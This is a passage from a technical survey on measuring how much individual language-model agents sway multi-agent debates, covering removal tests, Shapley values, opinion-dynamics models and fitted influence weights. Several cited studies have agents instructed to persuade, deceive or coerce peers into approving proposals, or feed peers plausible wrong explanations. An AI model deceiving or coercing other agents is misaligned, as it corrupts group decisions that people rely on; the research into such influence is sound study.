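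The reruns show that D influences the outcome, even though it lost the recorded discussion. D wrote the least, nobody adopted its answer, and it got no credit in a count of position shifts, but its presence lowers the probability of the wrong answer P by 20 points. B received half the replies but has no detectable effect on the outcome. These results cover only one question, so a researcher would have to repeat the test on many questions to describe the agents more generally.

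C's 60 points are harder to interpret because C is the chair. Without C, another agent has to run the discussion and write the synthesis, or the group has to vote instead. Removing C therefore changes the procedure as well as taking away C's arguments. If A chaired the runs without C, the researcher could add 100 runs in which A chairs and C stays as an ordinary member. If 45 of these ended on P, moving the chair would account for 25 of the 60 points and C's membership for the other 35.

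Removing an ordinary agent also changes the procedure somewhat. Going from four voters to three, for example, rules out a two-to-two tie, and every remaining agent has less to read. Replacing the agent keeps the group the same size, but then the result depends on the substitute. Lu and colleagues found a large difference between deleting agents and swapping their models. On a scale from 0 (all importance in one agent) to 1 (perfectly even), planning teams with a coordinator scored 0.58 with deletion and 0.93 with swapping. The teams needed a coordinator, but which model filled the role mattered much less.

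The same problem arises when an agent has several roles. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) studies agents that propose strategies, score one another's proposals and add to a shared memory. Its removal test removes an agent from all three roles at once, so it measures the agent's total contribution but not how much each role adds.

*The Trace Is the State* (2026) analyses how removing an agent changes what later agents read, which further complicates the test. Part of that change is the influence the test should measure, but part may come from the gap itself, for example if a peer's instructions still refer to the removed agent. The paper separates how far a removal shifts later agents' input from how much error that shift introduces, because a large shift need not cause a large error. Removing a message that no later agent reads causes neither a shift nor an error.

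### Backups and Shapley values

A removal test can show no effect for an agent that matters. Suppose two agents each know the one fact that settles a question. If only one is removed, the other can still supply the fact and the group succeeds, so each agent appears to have no influence. Removing both at once would show that the group needs at least one of them.

*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) accounts for this possibility when testing individual decisions, such as votes by agents playing the social deduction game Among Us. The test repeats a decision many times with parts of the agent's context deleted. If several items are backups for one another, deleting only the strongest should leave the decision at least half as frequent as before. Deleting all of them should cut the frequency to half or less, with no overlap between the 95% intervals.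 Replaying one decision takes much less compute than rerunning a discussion, but the test misses any earlier effect a message had by changing what other agents wrote.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, deals with backups by measuring what an agent adds to every possible subgroup of the others. If v(S) is the result achieved by subgroup S, and the full group N has n members, agent i's Shapley value is

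φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before agent i if all agents join in random order. Of the two agents that know the same fact, whichever joins first raises the result from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each is equally likely to join first, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

The number of runs rises quickly, because n agents form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subgroups. At 100 runs per subgroup, a group of four needs 1,500 runs, compared with 500 for the removal test above. A group of ten needs 102,300, compared with 1,100. *HiveMind* (2025) studies workflows in which agents pass material along fixed routes, so many subgroups can't produce any output and can be skipped. For seven agents, this reduces the number of subgroups from 128 (including the empty one) to 49. It doesn't help in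 a debate, where any subgroup can answer the question.

Testing many subgroups may not be worth the extra computation if the aim is only to find the most important agent. Lu and colleagues found that removing one agent at a time identified key agents as effectively as methods that try many subgroups, with between about a twelfth and a half of the computation. Their teams had four to six specialised agents working on planning, office tasks, research and coding. Removal tests may work less well when copies of one model debate a question, because one copy is more likely to be able to stand in for another.

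Shapley values are also easy to misread as influence within the actual discussion, because the subgroups include each agent working alone, with nobody to influence. With two agents, an agent's Shapley value is the average of what it achieves alone and what it adds to its partner's solo score. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 0.932 alone and had a Shapley value of 0.668 when paired with a smaller model, so it added only 0.404 to its partner's solo score. The Shapley value therefore mixes GPT-5's own ability with the effect of having it on the team.

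*Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) avoids reruns by letting a debate finish, then telling the agents to disregard one peer's responses and answer again. In a three-round debate among four agents, rerunning the debate without one agent uses about as many tokens as 21 average replies, plus the prompts containing the question. By the paper's formula, the introspection method uses about as many as three replies, plus the added instruction.

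The imagined and real removals changed the group's accuracy in the same direction in 14 of 18 comparisons, which covered three tasks, three group sizes and the removal of either a stronger or a weaker agent. This is encouraging but doesn't show that the effects are the same size. With three agents on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, actually removing a stronger agent reduced accuracy from 66.7% to 56.8%, while the imagined removal reduced it to 52.7%. The models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Baichuan2-7B, are also long outdated.

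Lu and colleagues found worse results with newer models. They asked a judging model to predict whether a team would still succeed at a planning task without certain members, then ran the reduced team. The judging model was wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, usually by predicting success when the team failed. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Debate adds another problem, because agents can't simply disregard a peer whose arguments have already shaped what everyone else wrote.

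### Changing what an agent contributes

A researcher can change an agent's message instead of removing the agent. *CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) does this for workflows in which agents pass work to one another. A language model rewrites one agent's output to differ as much as possible from the original while remaining a valid response to the same input. The rest of the workflow then runs again.

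The method converts outputs into numerical vectors and uses the distance between them to measure how much the final output changed (F) and how much the agent's own output changed (A). The first part of the score is

F − (agents still to run ÷ all agents run) × A

where "agents still to run" includes the one whose output changed. If this is the second of four agents, with A = 0.4 and F = 0.5, the result is 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.2. The subtraction keeps an agent from scoring highly just because its output changed a great deal. The second part counts changes in which agents run and in what order. In their experiments, Giloni and colleagues gave the first part a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of 0.4. If an agent runs more than once, its highest score counts.

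The test covered 30 systems with 230 functions between them. No true ranking of the agents existed, so a separate model was trained to predict each system's final output from how every agent had transformed its input. Agents were then ranked by their importance to that prediction. The two methods agreed on the most influential agent 76.1% of the time, compared with 49.3% for a ranking based on the network of connections and 15.9% for random choice. They agreed on the complete ranking 29.3% of the time.

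These figures don't establish that the method measures influence correctly. The reference ranking comes from a statistical association between agents' outputs and the result, which is weaker evidence of causation than changing an output and rerunning the system. The network ranking also did better at finding the top agent in fixed-sequence workflows (48% against 35%). In systems with a coordinator, both methods always picked the coordinator, an easy choice because every message passes through it.

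The method is computationally practical because testing all J agents in a workflow takes the equivalent of at most J(J + 1)/2 agent runs per query, or 91 for 13 agents. Applying toxic-content filters only to the higher-ranked half of the agents reduced running time by 27.7% compared with filtering all of them, but made the filters 4.8% less effective.

The score would need changes to work for a debate. Its second part is always zero if the speaking order is fixed. Its first part measures changes in text, but a synthesis that recommends approval may be worded much like one that recommends rejection, so counting how often the group's answer changes would be more informative. Because the rewritten message is as different as possible from the original, the test measures how much an agent could sway the result, which may be more than its original message did.

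### Measuring the effect of a message

An older measure compares an agent's message with the alternatives that agent might have sent. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, devised it to train agents playing simple games in which they gather apples. These agents learned from rewards and were not language models. An agent received an extra reward for influencing what others did, where its influence was

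Σ_{j≠k} D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s) ]

Here p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) gives the probabilities of agent j's possible actions in situation s, given agent k's action, and p(aⱼ | s) is the average of those probabilities over all the actions k might have taken, weighted by how likely k was to take each one. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first set of probabilities is from the second, and is zero if they are the same.

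Suppose B answers P with probability 0.8 after C argues for P, and with probability 0.2 after C argues for S. If C is equally likely to argue for either, B's average probability of answering P is 0.5. C's message for P then has an influence of 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.19. If C argues for P nine times out of ten, the average is 0.74 and the influence of the same message falls to 0.01, although its effect on B compared with a message for S is unchanged. A consistent agent can therefore appear to have little influence, because the measure compares B's response to the agent's usual message with an average that consists mostly of responses to that same message.

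The divergence also ignores direction. If C argued for P and this reduced B's probability of answering P from 0.5 to 0.2, the influence would again be 0.19. A researcher should also report which way B moved.

Jaques and colleagues expected influential messages to be useful. The receiving agents learned only from the game's rewards and could ignore messages, so they had no reason to respond to those that didn't help them. Language-model agents usually aren't trained this way during a debate, so this argument doesn't show that their most influential peer is worth following.

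For a multiple-choice question, a researcher with access to the model can read the probabilities of its answers directly. Batra and colleagues did this with edited peer messages. When an agent had answered X and its peer had answered Y, they calculated the log of the probability of Y minus the log of the probability of X. Compared with a prompt without peers, this difference rose for Qwen by 0.59 when the prompt included only the peers' final answers, by 1.31 when it included their reasoning without the final-answer line, and by 1.95 when it included the full messages. These increases multiplied the odds of Y over X by about 1.8, 3.7 and 7. The reasoning may still reveal which answer it supports, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of an argument from that of its conclusion.

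Changing only a message's label also had a large effect. Labelling a peer's message as the agent's own previous response raised the figure by 0.75 for Qwen, 1.09 for Llama and 1.30 for Gemma. Moving the message to another place in the prompt changed it by at most 0.03. A stated track record mattered more than a title. Describing a peer's record as strong instead of poor raised the figure by 0.56, 0.88 and 1.91 in the three models, while describing the peer as a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public raised it by 0.08, 0.01 and 0.79.

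Researchers can also leave the message in the prompt but prevent the model from using it. Most language models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. When Batra and colleagues blocked attention to the peers' messages from all the text after them, the measured influence disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell by 80% in Qwen. Three-quarters of Qwen's layers carry information forward in another way, which the block doesn't affect. Tracking influence through attention alone would therefore miss about a fifth of it in Qwen.

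Hao and colleagues kept a peer's wrong answer fixed and varied what accompanied it:

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With general text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With a plausible wrong explanation | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

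The percentages show how often an agent adopted the wrong answer. They are not typical rates, because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. A plausible explanation was the most effective message for every model, but empty text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely. Length may also explain some of the longer messages' effect.

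### Assigning an attempt at random

When an agent writes its own messages, an experimenter can control its instructions more easily than its behaviour. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested whether one agent could use persuasion, deception or coercion to get another to approve a proposal. They compared runs in which the first agent was told to use one of these methods with runs without such instructions. Some agents ignored the instructions, so the researchers estimated two effects.

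The effect of the instruction to influence a peer is the difference between all runs that included it and all runs that didn't. This comparison is fair because the experimenter assigns the instruction. Measuring the effect of actual attempts means excluding runs in which the agent made no attempt or broke the rules, for example by lying when told only to persuade. That comparison can mislead, because agents may attempt influence more often when their peer is already likely to approve.

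Suppose the peer approves 25 of 100 proposals without the instruction and 40 of 100 with it, so the instruction raises approval by 15 points. The first agent attempts persuasion in 60 of the runs with the instruction, and 33 of these (55%) end in approval. Comparison with the 25% baseline suggests that attempts raise approval by 30 points. But only seven of the 40 runs without an attempt (17.5%) end in approval, so the agent seems to have attempted persuasion where approval was already more likely.

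The complier average causal effect corrects for this by dividing the effect of the instruction by the share of runs in which it produced an attempt, which gives 15 / 0.6 = 25 points. This assumes that agents without the instruction make no attempts and that the instruction affects approval only by producing attempts. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption holds only partly in their experiment. For coercion, the correction reduced their estimate from 13.1 points to 9.5.

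Another weakness of the baseline is that runs without the instruction ended at the peer's first decision, while runs with it could continue after a rejection. Both estimates therefore include the effect of having more chances to win approval. A baseline with an equal number of turns would remove that effect.

The researchers ran each combination of two models and a scenario 100 times with the instruction and 100 times without it, then compared matching runs within each scenario. With dozens of combinations, a few would appear to show an effect by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so the researchers used a stricter threshold. The same design would suit a deliberation. A researcher could instruct C to argue for P in a randomly chosen half of the runs and for R in the other half, then compare how often the group ends on P. The comparison would include every run, whether or not C followed the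 instruction.

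## Influence weights from models of opinion change

Control runs and removal tests require many extra discussions. Researchers can instead use a single discussion, having agents report their beliefs in every round and fitting a model of opinion change to the numbers. A belief here is a probability for each possible answer, such as 0.7 for P and 0.1 each for Q, R and S. The fitted model gives every agent an influence weight, which is the share of the group's final belief that comes from that agent's initial belief, according to the model.

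### The DeGroot model

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the simplest such model in 1974. In every round, each agent replaces its belief with a weighted average of the beliefs from the previous round:

bᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t)

Here bⱼ(t) is agent j's belief in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight agent i gives it. An agent can give weight to its own belief as well as its peers', and the weights it gives add up to 1.

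Suppose agent 1 gives its own belief a weight of 0.9 and agent 2's a weight of 0.1, while agent 2 weights both equally. They initially assign the right answer probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. After one round they are at 0.18 and 0.50, after two at 0.21 and 0.34, and eventually both settle at 0.233. That is 0.833 times agent 1's initial belief plus 0.167 times agent 2's, and those two multipliers are the influence weights. The calculation is the same as for random-walk centrality, except that the links represent how much weight each agent gives the others' beliefs instead of who replies to whom.

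Averaging can make a group more accurate than its members, but only if the weights are spread widely enough. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a result by economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson, who showed that when members of a DeGroot group start with noisy but unbiased estimates, the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if no single agent keeps a large weight. The spread of the weights can be summarized by the effective sample size, 1 / Σπⱼ², where πⱼ is agent j's influence weight. Weights of 0.833 and 0.167 give 1.38, so the two agents reduce random error only as much as 1.38 equally weighted agents would. This assumes independent errors, but copies of one model tend to make the same errors.

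Liu and colleagues also distinguish the messages an agent receives from those that affect it. In their model, an agent scores each source by how much it sees of that source and how central the source is in the network. The weight it gives the source is proportional to this score raised to the power 1/β, where β is the width of the agent's attention. With scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weights equal the scores when β is 1, and become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 when β is 0.5. If attention is narrow enough and almost every agent scores the same source highest, the effective sample size stays at 8 or below no matter how large the group is.

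Spreading attention evenly only partly solves the problem, because an agent's position in the network can still give it more influence than the others. If a central agent exchanges messages with four others that never hear one another, it has half the total influence even when it divides its own attention equally. The effective sample size is then 3.2 instead of 5.

### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

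In a DeGroot group where everyone hears everyone else, directly or indirectly, the agents normally end in full agreement. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended the model in 1990 to allow for lasting disagreement by adding a constant pull back to each agent's initial belief. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply it to language-model agents in this form:

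bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σ_{j≠i} wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)

Stubbornness, γᵢ, is the weight the agent always gives to its initial belief, sᵢ. Retention, αᵢ, is the share of the remaining weight that goes to the agent's own latest belief, and the peer weights wᵢⱼ divide what is left among the other agents. An agent with a stubbornness of 0.2 and a retention of 0.5 therefore takes 20% of its new belief from its initial one, 40% from its latest one and 40% from its peers. If every agent has zero stubbornness, the model reduces to the DeGroot model.

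When the beliefs stop changing, each one is a weighted average of all the initial beliefs. In matrix notation, the final beliefs are

B* = (I − H)⁻¹ΓS, where H = (I − Γ)(A + (I − A)W)

The rows of S are the initial beliefs, Γ and A have the stubbornness and retention values on their diagonals, and W contains the peer weights. Row i of (I − H)⁻¹Γ shows how much of agent i's final belief comes from each agent's initial belief. Agent j's influence weight, πⱼ, is the average of column j. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

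With two agents and no retention, the calculation is short. If agent 1 has a stubbornness of 0.8 and agent 2 a stubbornness of 0.2, the beliefs stop changing when

b₁ = 0.8s₁ + 0.2b₂ and b₂ = 0.2s₂ + 0.8b₁

Solving these equations gives b₁ = 0.952s₁ + 0.048s₂ and b₂ = 0.762s₁ + 0.238s₂. The average of the two is 0.857s₁ + 0.143s₂, so the influence weights are 0.857 and 0.143.

If agent 1 gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 and agent 2 gives it 0.9, the group's average ends at about 0.21. If they swap initial beliefs, it ends at 0.79. The weights stay the same because they depend on how firmly each agent holds its initial belief, not on the belief's merit. Higher retention also increases an agent's weight. If agent 2 had a retention of 0.5, its influence weight would rise from 0.143 to 0.231.

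Abedini and colleagues show that if one agent never moves and the others have no stubbornness, the others all end up with that agent's belief, even if they give it little weight. This can take many rounds. Suppose four agents each give an immovable fifth agent a weight of 0.1, divide the other 0.9 equally among their remaining peers, and give none to their own current beliefs. The fifth agent's influence weight at equilibrium is 1, but after five rounds its belief accounts for only 53% of the group's average. For a short discussion, weights calculated for the last round describe the outcome better than equilibrium weights.

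### How closely agents follow the model

Researchers fit these equations afterwards as an approximation, and the language-model agents read and write messages without calculating them. Abedini and colleagues tested the approximation with six language models on two multiple-choice tasks, one on common sense and one on choosing software tools. Agents reported a probability for each option over ten rounds. The fitted equations explained 85% to 98% of the variation in these probabilities, depending on the language model and task. When the researchers fitted them only to the rounds up to round 7, the equations explained 77% to 97% of the variation in rounds 8 to 10.

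These figures may make the model look better than it is. The researchers note that beliefs usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after round 7 might do almost as well. They also instructed one agent in each group to keep defending a wrong answer, which makes stubbornness an obvious feature of the data.

The fit also depends on which language model the agents use. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that simulated conversations were largely consistent with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, except among Mistral Large agents. Conversations among Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek V3 agents were also consistent with the simpler DeGroot model, so a stubbornness term may not always be necessary.

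### Weights that change with the question

*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents' influence weights vary from question to question. If the weights were fixed, deliberation would amount to taking the same weighted average of the agents' initial answers every time. The paper compares deliberation to a mixture of experts, a machine-learning design in which a component called a router sets how much each specialised model contributes to an answer. Deliberation has a similar effect without a separate router if influence shifts to whichever agent is best on the question.

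In the experiments, groups of five agents all read one another's messages over five rounds. All the agents in a group ran the same model, which was GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen2.5-14B or Qwen2.5-72B. To make the agents differ, Bause and colleagues gave them roles such as mathematician or careless student, communication styles such as concise or emotional, or expertise in different subjects. In a neutral condition, the agents received no such instructions. The agents answered 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, 300 from BBQ, which tests for social bias, and 100 from CommonsenseQA. For each question, the researchers fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to the agents' reported probabilities and calculated the influence weights.

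The fitted parameters varied widely between questions, and influence was usually concentrated in a few agents. To find out which ones, the researchers measured how confident each agent was before the discussion. An agent's confidence is

C = 1 − H(s) / log d

where H(s) is the entropy of its initial belief and d is the number of options. It is 0 if the agent considers all options equally likely and 1 if it is certain of one. For four options, the belief (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) gives a confidence of 0.32, and (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) gives 0.88. Relative confidence is an agent's confidence divided by that of the second most confident agent in the group. An agent at 0.88 has a relative confidence of 2.7 if the runner-up is at 0.32, but only 1.1 if the runner-up is at 0.80.

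Confidence was the main driver of influence, and relative confidence predicted it better than absolute confidence. An agent's competence, measured as the probability it initially gave the correct answer, also predicted influence, as did its role and how closely it agreed with the group at the start. A model that combined these variables using many decision trees explained 70% of the variation in influence. It also predicted whether an agent would be the most influential in its group with 90% accuracy, a modest improvement over the 80% that always answering "no" would achieve with five agents.

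Bause and colleagues report that confident agents were more stubborn and that stubborn agents were more influential. Influence was more closely related to stubbornness than to competence, partly because the formula for influence weights multiplies each agent's column by its stubbornness. Confident agents were more often right in these experiments, so giving them influence tended to help. But there is still a real risk, because an agent that is confident and wrong would receive just as much influence.

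Varying weights should make a group more accurate than a fixed average if they favour the right agents. The study compared the groups' accuracy with two alternatives, an equal average of the initial beliefs and an average with one set of fitted weights for all questions. Each benchmark has 12 combinations of model and instructions, and averaging over them gives these differences:

| Benchmark | Deliberation minus equal average | Deliberation minus fixed weights |
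|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | +2.1 points | +1.3 points |
| BBQ | +0.8 points | 0.0 points |
| CommonsenseQA | +0.1 points | −0.6 points |

On MMLU-Pro, deliberation beat the equal average in all 12 combinations and the fixed weights in 11. On CommonsenseQA, it beat the fixed weights in only one. The evidence for useful routing therefore comes mostly from MMLU-Pro, and even there, we would need a reflection control to rule out that the agents improved just by thinking again.

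### When a group beats its best member

Bause and colleagues also derive the condition under which a group does better than its best single agent. They measure errors with the Brier loss, which is the sum over all options of the squared difference between the probability given and the truth (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others). The condition is

specialisation gain + diversity > routing regret

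Specialisation gain is how much loss a group could avoid by following the best agent on each question instead of the agent that is best overall. Diversity is the weighted spread of the agents' beliefs around their average, Σπⱼ‖sⱼ − s̄‖², which helps because differing errors partly cancel. Routing regret is the extra loss from giving weight to the wrong agent, calculated as the weighted average of the agents' losses minus the loss of the best agent on each question. All three are averages over questions.

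In this example, the stubborn agent 1 and agent 2 from before answer two questions with two options each. On the first question, agent 1 gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 and agent 2 gives it 0.9. On the second, agent 1 gives it 0.9 and agent 2 gives it 0.6. Agent 2 is better overall, with an average loss of 0.17 compared with 0.82 for agent 1. Following whichever agent is better on each question would give an average loss of 0.02, so the specialisation gain is 0.17 − 0.02 = 0.15.

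| Who gets the weight of 0.857 | Specialisation gain | Diversity | Routing regret | Group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 on both questions | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| The better agent on each question | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

When agent 1 dominates both times, routing regret far exceeds the gains, and the group does much worse than agent 2 alone. When the weight follows the better agent, the group does better than either member. The agents and their beliefs are the same in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from who has influence.

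The condition follows from algebra for any group whose output is a weighted average. Checking it requires the right answers, so it explains a group's performance afterwards, but researchers can't use it to decide in advance whether to trust the group. Bause and colleagues checked it question by question. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the condition usually held and the group usually beat its best member. Groups of Qwen2.5-72B agents lost to their best member more often, mostly on questions where the condition failed. Because the algebra is certain, this check mainly tests whether the fitted weights describe what the groups did.

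In practice, agents can't see who is competent, so influence has to follow signs such as confidence. This works only if confidence is well calibrated, meaning that more confident agents are right more often. Suppose a group has five specialists, each competent on a different fifth of the questions. On a four-option question, the competent agent assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9, and the others assign each option 0.25. By the formula in the paper, giving all the weight to one agent produces a lower Brier loss than averaging the five forecasts equally if the group picks an incompetent agent less than 68% of the time.

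This seems very forgiving, but it depends on the choice of loss. The equal average gives the right answer a probability of only 0.38, which the Brier loss penalises, but every other option gets less. If the group only has to name an answer, the equal average is right every time and routing can only make things worse.

Routing is more useful when the other agents share a mistake. Suppose the four non-specialists each assign probability 0.6 to the same wrong answer and 0.1 to the right one. The equal average then assigns 0.49 to the wrong answer and 0.26 to the right one, while following the confident specialist gives the right answer. But a confident agent with a wrong answer could mislead a correct majority in the same way.

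### Beliefs that leave the starting range

In both the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models, each agent's new opinion is a weighted average of existing opinions, so it can't be higher than the highest initial opinion or lower than the lowest. If three agents initially give an answer probabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, none of them can go above 0.65.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that real agents often move outside the range of the group's starting beliefs. Groups of three agents diagnosed ten cases from lists of symptoms, choosing among 42 diseases each time. The agents were arranged in a ring, so each read the answer of just one neighbour, and they revised their answers over five rounds. In one run, three Llama-3.1-70B agents started with nearly identical beliefs, yet the probability of the correct diagnosis rose from 0.60 to 0.93,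 an increase that no set of influence weights can account for.

To explain such cases, Pokharel and Dantu add a hidden anchor, a belief that the agent doesn't state but that keeps pulling on its answers:

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) − α Σ_{j∈Nᵢ} (xᵢ(k) − xⱼ(k)) − βᵢ(xᵢ(k) − bᵢ)

Here xᵢ(k) is the agent's stated belief in round k, Nᵢ is the set of neighbours it reads, α is the strength of their pull, bᵢ is the anchor and βᵢ is the strength of the anchor's pull. If the anchor equals the initial belief, this becomes a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model. If the anchor lies elsewhere, the agent's belief can leave the range of initial beliefs without any peer pulling it there.

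Adding parameters to a model never worsens its fit to known data, so the researchers tested the anchor on new runs. They fitted each model to two runs of a case and predicted the changes in a third. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than predicting the average change, and a negative score means worse than that.

| Model | Runs leaving the range by more than 0.10 | Friedkin-Johnsen score | Hidden-anchor score |
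|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77% | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 0.12 | −0.94 |

The hidden anchor helped clearly only with Llama. The Friedkin-Johnsen scores are far below the 77% to 97% that Abedini and colleagues reported, mainly because this test is harder. It requires predicting how beliefs change in a separate run, whereas a model can predict the level of a belief quite well by holding it constant. The tasks, networks and numbers of rounds also differ, so the two sets of figures don't directly contradict each other.

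The share of runs that left the range also depends on the 0.10 threshold. With a threshold of 0.02, it was about 75% for all three models. Even the close fits in Bause and colleagues' experiments could include larger departures on individual options. For GPT-5.4 Mini on MMLU-Pro without special instructions, the mean squared error was 0.0025. Over ten options, that could mean errors of about 0.11 on two options and none on the other eight.

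An unstated belief is one possible reason for leaving the range, but there are simpler ones. Agreement can be a good reason to become more confident. If two agents are each 60% sure of one of two options from independent evidence, someone who combines their evidence should be about 69% sure, whereas averaging gives 60%. The agents in this study had all read the same symptoms, so agreement gave them little new evidence, but they may have treated it as if it were new. They might also have grown more confident just from answering repeatedly, which a reflection control would reveal.

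Leaving the range also isn't a sign of better reasoning. The Llama groups moved the most but reached the correct diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) raises the related objection that agents can have biases that don't depend on their initial opinions, which the Friedkin-Johnsen model doesn't represent. The paper also considers models in which agents give more weight to peers with similar views. In such a model, an agent's influence changes during the discussion as other agents' opinions move towards or away from its own, so a single weight can describe only its average influence.

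### Larger models in the naming game

Simple averaging also doesn't fit the naming game described earlier, because nearly every population ends up using just one of the three models' labels. Averaging three equally common labels would leave a mixture unless one model had a weight of 1. Different labels win in different trials, so that model would need a weight of 1 in some trials and 0 in others.

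Minegishi and colleagues therefore use a different model, in which agents exaggerate the majority in their memory. If mₖ is the share of label k in an agent's memory, the agent says that label with probability

xₖ = mₖ[1 + w(mₖ − Σₗ mₗ²)]

An agent whose assertion strength, w, is 0 says each label in proportion to how often it has heard it. If one of two labels makes up 60% of an agent's memory, the agent says that label 60% of the time when w is 0, 72% when w is 2.52 and 77% when w is 3.44. Common labels therefore become more common, and they spread faster among agents with a high w.

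In the three open-weight families for which the researchers fitted this model, assertion strength rises with model size:

| Family | Large model | Medium model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.44 | 3.19 | 2.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.91 | 1.55 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.01 | 1.92 | 0.80 |

Within each family, ranking the models by these values gives the same order as ranking them by how often their labels won. In Gemma 4 populations, the large model's label won 78% of trials, compared with 33% expected by chance. It won more often when agents remembered more labels. With 24 agents, it won 42% of trials when they remembered six labels and 78% when they remembered 40.

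The larger models have an advantage because their agents more reliably repeat the majority label in their memory, which in the beginning is their own. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that this consistency comes from in-context learning, the ability to pick up and continue patterns in a prompt, which larger models do better. The advantage isn't quite the same as stubbornness in the Friedkin-Johnsen sense, because these agents also move away from their own label at first and have no permanent pull back to it.

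The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The researchers estimated the assertion strengths from the same trials whose winners they wanted to explain, so the match shows consistency but isn't a prediction. For the commercial models, the method didn't separate large models from medium ones. It also works poorly in the 7% to 9% of trials that a small model's label won, where the population often moves opposite to the direction the opinion model implies. The researchers could largely fix this by letting each agent's strength apply to whatever label it is currently saying, but the revised version no longer predicts which label should win. Size also doesn't predict persuasion when pairs of agents exchange arguments.

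### Few rounds and many parameters

The reliability of a fitted weight depends on the data used to fit it. For five agents that all hear one another, the Friedkin-Johnsen model has 25 free parameters per question: five for stubbornness, five for retention and 15 for peer weights. Five rounds of revision on a five-option question provide at most 100 independent numbers, and these carry much less information if the agents soon agree. If two peers hold the same belief in every round, the model can estimate how much weight an agent gives them together but not how it divides that weight between them.

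Different parameter values can also produce the same final beliefs. An agent with a stubbornness of 0.2 and a retention of 0.5 ends with the same belief as one with a stubbornness of 0.33 and no retention. The influence weights are equal in both cases, but the stubbornness value is hard to interpret on its own unless beliefs in the early rounds help tell the cases apart.

Agreement creates a more serious problem. Bause and colleagues found that agents consistently reached consensus. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, agents with differing beliefs reach consensus only when most stubbornness values are close to zero, and the influence weights then depend on tiny differences between those values. Suppose two agents have a retention of 0.5 and start at 0.1 and 0.9. If their stubbornness values are 0.02 and 0.005, their influence weights are 0.80 and 0.20. If both values are 0.02, each weight is 0.50.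 But after five rounds, the group's average is 0.485 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, a difference that a small error in the reported probabilities could hide.

Bause and colleagues excluded 4% of their fits from the analysis of influence because the calculation became numerically unstable in this way. Pokharel and Dantu report a similar difficulty with their hidden anchors, and caution that a single run identifies only the product of an anchor's strength and its position. Depending on the model, between 46% and 87% of the confidence intervals for an individual agent's anchor strength included zero. Researchers should therefore report how much the weights vary when they refit the model to resampled data, as well as how closely the model matches the beliefs.

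The measured beliefs are uncertain too. In the question-answering experiments, agents wrote down their probabilities in response to a prompt. An agent that writes "0.8" may not give that answer in 80% of repeated attempts, and one that tends to copy its earlier numbers will look stubborn even if its reasoning has changed. Researchers can check by asking the same question several times or, where they have access, by reading the model's answer probabilities. Minegishi and colleagues made such a comparison in the naming game and found that a label's share of an agent's memory correlated at 0.83 to 0.93 with how often the agent said it.

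Weights fitted to one arrangement of agents may not apply to another. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* points out that the fitted peer weights reflect both the agents' own tendencies and the network used. An agent with a high weight at the centre of a network might have a low one at the edge.

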